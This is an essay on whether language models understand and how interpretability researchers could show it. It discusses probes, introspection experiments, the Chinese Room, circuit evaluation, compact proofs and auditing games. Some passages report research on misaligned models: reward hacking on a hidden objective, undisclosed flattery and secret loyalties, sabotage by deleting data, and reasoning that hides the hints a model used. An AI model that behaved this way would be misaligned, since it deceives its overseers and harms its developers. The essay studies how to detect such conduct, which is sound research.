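The usual candidate is a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. One early classifier trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones, so it was not detecting truth in general. Later studies found directions that generalized better. Friedman and Duede worry that even these might track something close to truth, such as what experts widely believe, rather than truth itself.

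Their main worry is that a state could meet every condition on the list and still not be a belief. People sometimes *accept* a claim for practical purposes without believing it. A builder may plan as though it will rain all week because a flooded site would be expensive. If flooding became cheap to fix, she would change her plans without changing her opinion of the weather. To find out whether she believes it will rain, we would have to see what she does as the stakes and the evidence change. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

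The criticism matters here because several accounts of understanding require beliefs or knowledge. It also suggests a parallel problem. A feature that becomes active for correct medical explanations and affects a model's diagnoses might reflect a grasp of how diseases cause symptoms, or only familiarity with what textbooks say. The two would lead to different diagnoses in cases where the textbook account doesn't fit the patient.

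Friedman and Duede take a lesson from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2017. Researchers had studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that cover only a small area. When they tested signals that covered only a small area in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Friedman and Duede similarly want researchers to observe language models with different prompts, tools and conversation histories. They recommend *severe* tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested.

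Williams and colleagues wrote earlier, but their argument is in effect a reply. They agree that studying behaviour is indispensable but think that contrasting it with studying mechanisms is misleading. Interventions already depend on watching what the model does, and strange failures are often clues to which algorithm to look for. They also reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because a mechanism can be a whole system or one of its parts.

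Researchers could also use internal measurements to tell belief from acceptance, by giving a model the same evidence with different stakes and checking whether the internal state changes along with the decision. This would answer the objection to probes on a fixed set of sentences, while accepting that researchers need to vary the context. Friedman and Duede say that interpretability may produce important results, and object mainly to relying on it alone. They also admit that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

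Beckmann and Queloz give a reason to think that behaviour is fragile evidence too. Even wide success can't show whether a model relies on a few principles or many shortcuts. To design a severe test, a researcher has to know how a model without the ability might still pass, and she can learn this by looking inside. If she knows that one mechanism estimates the size of a sum while another finds its last digit, she can choose addition problems where a slightly wrong estimate would give the wrong tens digit. A model that adds by a general method should have no special trouble with these problems.

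## Does understanding need reasons, a history or experience that these tests leave out?

Even if a model passed every behavioural test and researchers had traced the circuits behind its answers, a philosopher could still deny that it understands anything. The philosopher might argue that it has no beliefs, can't give its own reasons, has had no contact with the things it writes about, or has no experience. Evidence bears much more directly on some of these objections than on others.

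### Can a model know anything if it has no beliefs?

Khalifa treats understanding as a kind of knowledge, and philosophers usually think knowing something involves believing it. Chen and colleagues point out that such accounts are hard to extend to machines because nobody has settled whether current AI systems believe anything. They suggest one could replace belief with some other internal representation of causes or explanations, but the account would no longer be Khalifa's.

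In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong, based partly on the Othello and modular-addition experiments. They find the evidence about action inconclusive, and which evidence would settle the question depends on one's theory of belief.

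According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever its internal workings. An AI coding agent divides a task into steps, writes code, runs tests and changes its plan when they fail, so it seems natural to say that it believes a test has failed and wants to fix the fault. Goldstein and Levinstein see several complications. The user supplies the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of the last one, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies with no clear order among them. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change in the wording of a question can make a model behave very differently.

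They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. Researchers could try to tell these apart by looking inside the model. Suppose it tells one parent that a medicine is safe for children and tells another that it isn't. If the model is only telling one of them what they want to hear, some internal state about the medicine should stay the same while the answer changes. If there are two agents, that state should change too.

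*Representationalists* hold that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Goldstein and Levinstein think the question is easier to settle for a representationalist than for an interpretationist, because behavioural evidence is limited, while researchers can inspect all of a model's activations. A representationalist might require, for example, that the model mark claims as true or false and use the marks to decide what to write, but researchers dispute whether anyone has found such marks. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed standards for identifying beliefs inside models, similar to the list Friedman and Duede criticise, and judged the evidence inconclusive.

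The philosopher Grace Helton adds the condition that a belief must be able to change in response to strong contrary evidence. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but the model does respond to evidence within a conversation. For example, if a user mentions that a bridge has closed, a model can plan a route that avoids it. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that Helton's condition may allow a model to have beliefs in its activations during a conversation, but not in its weights.

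*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) suggests that the weights might instead contain *tacit knowledge*, a term from the philosopher Martin Davies for something between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A traditional database has explicit knowledge when it stores the statement that Paris is the capital of France and looks it up when someone asks. Mere conformity requires only that a system's answers fit the rule. If every cat in a set of pictures has pointy ears and slit pupils, a program that identifies the cats conforms to both a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, whichever it uses. To have tacit knowledge of a rule, a system needs an internal structure that corresponds to the rule and causes its answers, though people may need a lot of interpretation to identify that structure.

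Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that large language models can, and cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence. They edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then said that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Since one edit changed the answers to several related questions, those answers probably had a common cause inside the model.

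But a tower's location is an isolated fact, and Khalifa thinks understanding requires knowing that one thing explains another. To test for that with a similar edit, researchers could try to make a model treat sunlight, not moisture, as the cause of rust, and then ask it where to store iron tools. If the model said that sunlight causes rust but still recommended a dry, sunny place over a damp, dark one, the edit would have changed what it says about rust without changing the knowledge behind its advice.

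### Does someone who understands have to be able to say why?

Chicken-sexers sort newly hatched chicks into males and females. In the philosophers' version of the example, a chicken-sexer does this reliably but can't say how. It seems fine to say that she knows which chicks are female. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Linda Zagzebski thinks understanding is different. It would be strange to say that someone understands the American Civil War if he can't explain it or describe how its parts are related. Grimm has defended the opposite view, that understanding can be inarticulate. His example of the levers fits this view, since a person who has learned what each lever does by moving it could predict the effects without having words for them.

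Models can often explain their answers in words, but the explanations may not describe the computation that produced those answers. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the one and then added the tens. They traced the computation again in this conversation and found the same parallel paths as before, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. They propose that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned separately how to add.

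The model gave a good explanation of why the sum is 95, but a false account of how it had worked it out. It meets Zagzebski's standard for understanding if she requires only the kind of explanation a historian gives of the Civil War. But she also thinks that people's understanding is transparent to them, and the model does not meet that condition.

The mechanism itself is a reasonable candidate for inarticulate understanding, because the model uses it in unfamiliar settings. The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 also became active on a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and would last about 39 minutes, and in a list of academic references, where it had to predict the year a journal's volume 36 appeared. When researchers replaced this feature with the one for two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The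 model could apply the method where nobody had written out a sum, although it described a different method when asked. This method covers only a small piece of arithmetic, so the case supports Grimm's view better for simple abilities than for a subject like the Civil War.

Asking models to reason in writing before they answer doesn't remove the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning usually didn't acknowledge them.

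### Which of its own states can a model report?

A correct self-description is not enough to show that a model has access to its internal states. It may call itself a transformer only because training taught it the phrase, an example from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

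- The report correctly describes the internal state.
- Changing the state would change the report.
- The state influences the report from inside, so the model isn't inferring it from text it has already produced.
- The report comes from a representation of the state, and is not just the state turning into words, as when an urge to say "love" makes the model say "love".

Experiments have given mixed results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it had information the records didn't contain. This advantage appeared only on simple tasks. Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own internal probabilities no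 better than they matched other models' probabilities.

Some apparent successes at introspection may have simpler explanations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text did just as well, so the models may not have needed to introspect. In another test, models had to detect whether someone had tampered with their activations, but they couldn't reliably distinguish this from tampering with the input. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids part of this problem by changing the activations while keeping the text the same, so the text can't reveal the change. But this alone doesn't show that the model could tell an internal change from a strange input.

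Researchers also disagree about what counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss a model that correctly worked out its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses the next token. They call this a minimal case of introspection, but deny that a model introspects when it describes the process behind its "creative" writing. If the model worked out its temperature from how odd its own sentences looked, the third criterion above would exclude the temperature case too.

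In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ask which internal states a model can report. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates a direction in the activations for every token. On average across a thousand texts, this direction makes the model more likely to say that token, immediately or later. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, the model said it had thought of rugby.

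They then split each concept's full activation pattern into a part made from these directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the pattern. But swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's pattern put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

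The information a model reports can also differ from the information it uses to write. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the model needed the reportable information to answer questions about the language, but not to write Spanish.

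This gives Zagzebski some support, because the states that the model can report are also the ones it relies on when it has to apply information to a new question. When the researchers suppressed these states more broadly, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Being able to put something into words could therefore be useful evidence of flexible understanding, even if understanding doesn't require it. This evidence is limited, since the lens detects only concepts that a single token can name, and having a word ready to say is much less than having a reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the words it needed to describe how it adds, but it still described the method incorrectly.

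A probe can also decode information that the model isn't ready to put into words. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) studied models that navigate small mazes. In gpt-oss-20b, a linear probe predicted the direction that the model would choose with 80% accuracy at the most promising points in its reasoning. The Jacobian lens alone, using the direction word it ranked highest, was about 27% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. Researchers who find information with a probe therefore still have to check whether the model can report it.

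### Do a model's words refer to anything?

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a book of instructions. People pass him messages in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to work out which symbols to send back. He seems to understand Chinese, but Searle says that he doesn't, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. A common reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still not understand a word. More tests wouldn't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on how good the answers are and how the room produces them.

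The Chinese Room can support two complaints, that the symbols have no connection to the things they are about and that nobody in the room has the experience of understanding. *Do Zombies Understand?* (Goldstein and Stanovsky, 2024) quotes a later statement by Searle that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". Intentionality is the property of being about something, so Searle had both complaints in mind.

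Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 octopus thought experiment concerns only the connection between words and things. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in and learns the patterns well enough to imitate either person, although it has never seen anything on land. Then one of the people invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus's imitation would eventually fail, because it can't connect the words to the world.

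Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on what the octopus can represent, but they think the argument overlooks that a clever enough octopus could use patterns in the messages to form hypotheses about things it can't observe, as scientists do with things too small to see. They mention an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from a hidden process. The networks' activations had a geometrical structure that matched the best possible estimates of the process's state. A system can therefore learn about the source of its data without observing it directly.

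Learning the structure of something may still not be enough to refer to it. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that different things can have the same structure, so structure alone doesn't determine which of them a representation is about. Some philosophers appeal to history to explain what does. When people today say "Napoleon", they refer to the French emperor because they learned the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to people who knew him. Models learned the name from text that people in this chain wrote. Mandelkern and Linzen have argued along these lines that a model's words can refer if the model belongs to our linguistic community, even if it has no beliefs or intentions. Critics reply that to refer, a speaker needs perception and bodily action, or an intention to communicate.

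Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words can refer, that doesn't show that the model understands them. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a person who recites French sentences phonetically without knowing any French. Her sentences may be about Paris, because French speakers gave the words their meanings, but she doesn't understand them. A critic who demands more than reference therefore still has no answer.

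Tests can reveal little about a system's history, as another example from Chen and colleagues shows. An AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, from many conversations. By coincidence, another Alex is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in the same internal state. People may be inclined to say that it understands only the Alex it has talked to. No exam or probe could reveal the difference, since the system's answers and activations would be the same either way. The relevant evidence would be a record of whom it talked to. Similarly, a company's records of its training data could show whether a model learned about strawberries from photographs, descriptions or text that another model made up.

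The objection also applies to fewer systems than it once did, because many models now learn from images as well as text, and some control robots. Someone who thinks the octopus fails only because it has never seen land should be less confident that a model trained on photographs of catapults would fail too.

### Does it have to feel like something to understand?

The sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the earth. Someone can know this and still feel she has only a vague idea of the difference until she sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. McSweeney uses a similar example in *Understanding in Science and Philosophy* to describe a kind of grasping that consists in experience. On McSweeney's account, the person has an abstract thought about the two sizes and an experience of the ball and peppercorn, and she grasps the sizes when she recognises that the thought and the experience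 are about the same thing. McSweeney reports that David Bourget argued in 2017 that all grasping must consist in experience.

McSweeney separates this kind of grasping from knowledge. A person could grasp the false claim that the sun is twice the size of the earth by looking at a badly made model. They could also know the correct explanation of a disease without any sense of what it describes. So even if machines have no experience and therefore lack McSweeney's kind of grasping, they might still meet Khalifa's conditions.

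De Regt's claim that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding is older than Bourget's paper and concerns something else. De Regt means the "aha" that can accompany a bad explanation, whereas Bourget and McSweeney mean an experience of the subject itself. De Regt's own test of understanding is more relevant. Someone who has seen the bowling ball and the peppercorn can tell at once that roughly a hundred earths would fit side by side across the sun. If the experience matters because it makes such conclusions easy to draw, a machine might draw them in some other way. But if the experience matters for its own sake, correct conclusions can't show that a machine has it.

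Experience seems most important for understanding other people. When a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is, she means that the girl lacks experience, not that she misuses the word. Chen and colleagues suggest that even here, experience could be a cause of understanding and not a part of it. Perhaps nobody can form an accurate mental model of love without having been in love, but understanding love would consist of having that model. If a machine could acquire an equally good model from novels and letters, it would understand love too.

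Goldstein and Stanovsky think disagreement about consciousness lies behind the whole debate over whether language models understand. They imagine a chatbot called Z, whose code and training data are public. Z does at least as well as people on every possible language test, apparently without any subjective experience. They use it to separate two definitions:

- A model *functionally* understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert.
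- A model *consciously* understands a task if it functionally understands it and also has subjective experience.

By the functional definition, chess programs understand chess. According to Goldstein and Stanovsky, anyone who says that Z doesn't understand must think that understanding requires consciousness.

That last step needs more argument. They answer the objection that Z might be a giant lookup table by saying that a finite table would fail on some of the unlimited number of possible sentences. But passing every test doesn't give Z a history. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller that understanding needs contact with the world could deny that Z understands, whether or not Z is conscious.

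Evidence about a machine's experience is hard to get, because researchers have no widely accepted way to measure experience. One approach is to look for processes that theories associate with consciousness in people. Global workspace theory holds that we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the states their lens detects play a similar role in a language model. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several close similarities between these states and the human workspace. But in the brain, signals travel back and forth in loops, whereas the model shares information within a single pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. To conclude that it does, one would have to assume that a workspace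 produces experience as well as making information available for reasoning and speech.

### What does a denial of understanding predict?

People often argue that a model will fail at something because it doesn't really understand. Whether this follows depends on what they think the model lacks. Z has no experience and passes every test by definition, so the claim that a system lacks experience doesn't by itself predict a lower score on any test.

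Some philosophers think consciousness has a function, which would make Z impossible. They can make predictions if they say which tasks need consciousness and why. Others state a requirement that no performance could meet. In 1949 the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that a machine would equal the brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. A machine could write a superb sonnet and still fail this condition, so the condition gives no reason to expect machines to write bad sonnets.

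Other denials do predict something, usually with help from a further assumption.

| What the critic says | What this predicts by itself | An assumption that would add a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It has no experience | Nothing | Some task can't be done without experience |
| Its words don't refer to anything | Nothing | The task needs facts that text doesn't convey |
| It can't report its own reasons | Wrong or missing accounts of how it reached an answer | It needs the same information for flexible reasoning |
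| It has no stable beliefs, in the interpretationist sense | Behaviour that changes from one context to another | The changes affect the task in question |
| It has no unified representation of the subject | Nothing definite | The task includes cases where its separate rules are missing or conflict |

Knowing from a model's history that it learned from text written by other models doesn't settle whether it will perform better or worse. Chen and colleagues note that such training can improve performance, although it weakens the model's connection to the world. But repeating the process over several generations can ruin performance, because the models lose information about the original data.

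The claim that a system has no unified representation can be much more informative. Anyone who knows which entries are in LOOK-UP's table can predict which times it will have no answer for. Prediction is harder with the taxi networks. The network trained on shortest routes and the one trained on random walks both had flawed maps, but detours badly disrupted only the shortest-route network. To predict failures like this, one has to know which connections are missing and whether the system has another way to get the answer, not just that its representation is fragmented.

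Suppose a hospital is considering a diagnostic model, and a researcher finds that the model represents heart disease and kidney disease separately, with no link between them. The doctors then know to test it on patients who have both. If a philosopher told them instead that the model has no experience of illness, they would learn nothing about which patients it will misdiagnose.

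## When do researchers count as understanding a model?

The researcher who found no link between heart disease and kidney disease in the hospital's model could tell the doctors which patients to test the model on. By Sharkey and colleagues' definition, she understood something about how the model makes decisions, because she used knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour. They want such predictions to succeed "even on arbitrary inputs", but they also count other practical uses of that knowledge, such as controlling a network or designing a better one.

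A colleague who ran the model on a hundred patients with both diseases might predict its mistakes equally well. She wouldn't count as understanding the model, because her predictions would be based on its past results rather than its mechanisms. Someone who could switch off an unwanted behaviour by editing the right activations would count, even if she could predict little else about the model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) instead defines the field's aim as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms". This definition makes the explanation itself the goal, regardless of how people use it, but gives no way to tell whether anyone has understood it.

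### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 chip used in early Apple and Atari computers. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked which games still worked. Removing some of the transistors stopped only Donkey Kong.

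A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might conclude that those transistors were for Donkey Kong. An engineer knows that no transistor on the chip is specific to any one game. Each does a tiny part of a general operation, such as adding two numbers, which one game may need at a moment when the others don't. The experiment correctly identified the effect of removing each transistor, so it supported some predictions. But it didn't reveal how the chip was organised, which an engineer would need to know to repair it or to predict what it would do with a fourth game.

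Engineers designed the chip so that people could describe it in layers, from transistors up to adders and memory. Nobody designs the weights of a neural network that way. In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that the code is far easier to understand than the trained network. If nobody can compress the weights into something a person can grasp, people might understand how the network learns without understanding how it recognises a dog.

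The modular-addition network was highly compressible, since a few trigonometric formulas could replace most of its hidden layer. A network that recognises thousands of kinds of objects may not be, because there is so much to know about what the objects look like. Length is also an imperfect guide to what people can understand, since a ten-line program can take a person years to work through by hand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers should judge explanations partly by how short they are, but concedes that the standard measures assume unlimited computing power and are therefore poor models of people.

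### Predicting a neuron from its description

One way to test an explanation of a model is to see whether someone else can use it to predict what the model will do. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the explaining and the predicting. They showed GPT-4 some texts together with the activations of a single neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what seemed to activate it. GPT-4 then used only this description to estimate how active the neuron would be on each token of other texts. The score measured how closely these estimates followed the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

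The researchers did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. A low score could mean that the description was bad, that GPT-4 made poor use of it, or that the neuron had no short description. A high score is good evidence about when a neuron becomes active, but not about what it contributes to the output. A description can also score highly without any person predicting anything. Someone who read all 307,200 descriptions would still have to find out how the neurons work together.

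### The right parts of a circuit

Researchers who propose a circuit usually have to show that they have found all the parts that matter and no others. Kevin Wang and colleagues did this for GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). The model correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that John's name occurs twice, others keep attention away from John, and others copy the remaining name.

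*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out the three standards that such studies use. F measures performance on the task, M is the whole model and C is the circuit.

- A circuit is *faithful* if F(C) is close to F(M). In Wang and colleagues' study, the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's average preference for the correct name.
- It is *complete* if |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of its parts, where the backslash means "without".
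- It is *minimal* if, for every part v, there is some set K of other parts such that removing v as well as K makes a large difference to F.

The sets K are needed because networks often have backups. Suppose head A copies the name, and head B does so only when A is missing. A circuit containing only A is faithful but not complete, because removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, while the model still answers correctly using B. The circuit containing both heads passes the completeness test. B counts as necessary because removing it ruins the answer once A is gone, even though removing B alone changes nothing.

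Wang and colleagues found backup heads of this kind. Their circuit behaved much like the model when they removed parts at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, so the circuit was not fully complete. Its 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, too many to check easily. Even a circuit that passed all three tests perfectly would only be a list of the right parts, and someone could produce that list without knowing what any of the heads does.

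### Shorter proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, devised a test in which knowing what a network's parts do is useful. Suppose someone wants to prove that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. Running it on every possible input gives the exact share and requires no understanding, but takes a very long time. Someone who knows how the network works can deal with many inputs at once, which makes the proof shorter.

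Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The networks all used much the same method. Each increase of one in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, and the network copies the number that gets the most attention. If the numbers are 3, 20, 30 and 31, then 31 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 30, and 3 and 20 get almost none.

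| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole mechanism | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole mechanism, without one refinement | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because, in these networks, correct answers on certain simple inputs guarantee correct answers on more varied ones. The last two proofs differ in how they treat parts of the network that depend on the same number. Suppose one part adds 10 points when the number is low and none when it is high, and another part does the reverse. Together they always add 10. A proof that assumes the worst case for each part separately gives a total of 0, which would require the number to be both high and low. A researcher who knows what each part mainly depends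 on can avoid this, and here that knowledge doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

Researchers have to consider a proof's length and its guarantee together, since anyone can prove in one line that a network is right at least 0% of the time. Gross and colleagues also measured how much of a network's behaviour each proof left to observation, and found that shorter proofs generally left less. Proofs of the same kind gave better guarantees for networks that fitted the simplified description more closely.

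The method handles small, disorderly errors poorly. Any simplified description ignores some minor effects, and a proof has to cover the worst way these could combine. If each of ten steps could at most double an earlier error, the proof would have to allow for an error of 0.01 growing to about 10. In the real network the errors may nearly cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why they do.

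*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove the need to write each proof by hand. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but finds features that several layers share. The paper shows how one could in principle turn these features into a proof. The resulting guarantee is informative for a single layer, but for a whole model the errors are still so large that it is useless.

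Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two groups published incompatible accounts of how small networks perform a generalised version of clock addition. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, Wu and colleagues later showed that a more detailed explanation of this task lets a proof of the same length give a better guarantee.

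### How much is left to explain?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) asks for an estimate of a network's accuracy instead of a guarantee, and the estimate has to come from the network's structure, not from trying it on examples. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of tiny networks for testing methods of making such estimates. ARC says it fully understands a network when the surprise in its explanation is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training the network, with both measured in bits.

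The smallest model that ARC describes has ten weights and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers. To explain its accuracy, the researchers checked 14 yes-or-no facts about the weights and made four comparisons, which add up to 18 bits. They also found two pairs of values that matched to within one part in 2¹¹, and each match counts for 11 bits. The total is 40 bits, which is plausibly about the amount of selection that training had to do. Their explanation predicted one error in 13,000 answers, very close to the real rate.

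ARC thinks it more or less understands a network with 32 weights. It does not yet understand one with 432 weights, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One of them keeps track of the largest number up to the step before last. But most of the others had too many connections to separate, and the researchers couldn't use what they knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. Many circuit studies would report five explained neurons as a success, but ARC calls the explanation incomplete.

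ARC's more modest target is an estimate at least as accurate as random sampling would give with the same computing power. In an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) said even this was still surprisingly difficult for networks with dozens to hundreds of weights.

### Finding a planted objective

Jonas and Kording could judge their methods because they already knew how the chip worked. Researchers can create a similar situation by hiding something in a model and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The model first learned about errors that these programs supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and then practised exploiting some of them. It later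 exploited others that training had never rewarded.

Marks and colleagues then gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its objective or training. Three teams found the objective, using a mixture of sparse autoencoders, questions to the model and searches of its training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages, without access to its weights or training data.

The organisers knew the answer, so a plausible but wrong explanation couldn't win. But identifying a model's objective is different from explaining how the model carries it out. A team could have won by finding the right documents in the training data, without looking inside the model. A planted objective may also be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

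One model with one hidden behaviour gives little basis for comparing methods, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or having secret loyalties, that the models don't disclose when asked. The researchers also built an AI agent that audits the models with whichever tools they give it. If the agent finds and reports a hidden behaviour, people learn that the behaviour exists, but they may not follow how the agent found it.

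Also in 2026, Anthropic trained three versions of a model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, and used them in another blind auditing game. It didn't train these models to evade an audit, so an audit that missed them could hardly be relied on to catch a model that tried to evade it.

### What the philosophers would count

On De Regt's account, scientists understand a theory when they can recognise its consequences without exact calculation. A person who knows how the largest-number networks work can see without exact calculation that 30, 30, 30 and 31 should be a hard case, because the three smaller numbers together get nearly as much attention as the largest. Having a computer run the two million steps of a compact proof doesn't give her this ability, but she needed it, or something like it, to design the proof.

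Khalifa thinks that understanding requires knowing a correct explanation, and that people understand better when they have compared it with the alternatives. The winners of the auditing game know that the model puts chocolate in its recipes to get a high score. So on Khalifa's account they understand something about its behaviour without knowing the mechanism, though they would understand more if they knew that too. A list of 26 attention heads provides less understanding, since it doesn't explain why the model writes "Mary".

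Elgin allows false claims at the centre of a good theory. Some of the compact proofs treat attention as if it depended only on how large each number is, although other influences have a small effect. The researchers know this simplification is false, just as a physicist knows the ideal gas law is false, and their proof accounts for the error by giving a weaker guarantee. Elgin would accept that they understand the network through this simplification. They also understand it on Pritchard's view, because they don't believe the simplification is true.

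### Valid explanations and good ones

Some interpretability researchers are less relaxed about fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that an explanation is a valid mechanistic one only if it meets four conditions:

- **Model-level.** It is about the network itself, not a product that adds tools, prompts or a rule for choosing words.
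- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to ideas that help people think about it.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes step by step from cause to effect, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The explanation "the model wants a high score" fails the third condition, although it was the winning answer in the auditing game. It can still be a good explanation of a different kind. The first condition also limits what a valid explanation can cover, because many AI products now combine several models with search engines and other software, and their behaviour may depend on the combination.

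Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to match a network's intermediate steps as well as its answers. Suppose someone explains a network that picks the largest of four numbers by saying that it compares the first two, keeps the larger, compares that with the third, and so on. This procedure would give almost the same answers as the network, so the explanation would be *behaviourally* faithful. But it would not be *explanatorily* faithful, because the network processes all four numbers at once.

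Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers should try to extract. Williams and colleagues would instead let researchers divide up a network in whatever way serves their purpose. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on the concepts she already has and how much precision she needs, which brings the two views closer. Each of a network's answers could have one causal history, and there could still be several good descriptions of that history.

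In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn to how to choose between valid explanations. They collect "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy and simplicity are the familiar ones. An explanation is also better if it works on data that nobody had when they proposed it, appeals to general laws, and is *hard to vary*. They define the last of these with the quantity

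log P(data | E) − k(E),

where E is the explanation and k(E) its complexity. E is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers this number, by making it fit worse or by making it more complicated. An explanation that somebody can easily patch after each failed prediction does badly.

Another virtue, *co-explanation*, is how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than separately. Suppose an explanation implies that a model will answer two questions either both in French or both in English, with equal probability. Each answer has a 1/2 probability of being in French, so if the answers were independent, the probability of two French answers would be 1/4. Under the explanation, it is 1/2. Co-explanation is the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first, which here is log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

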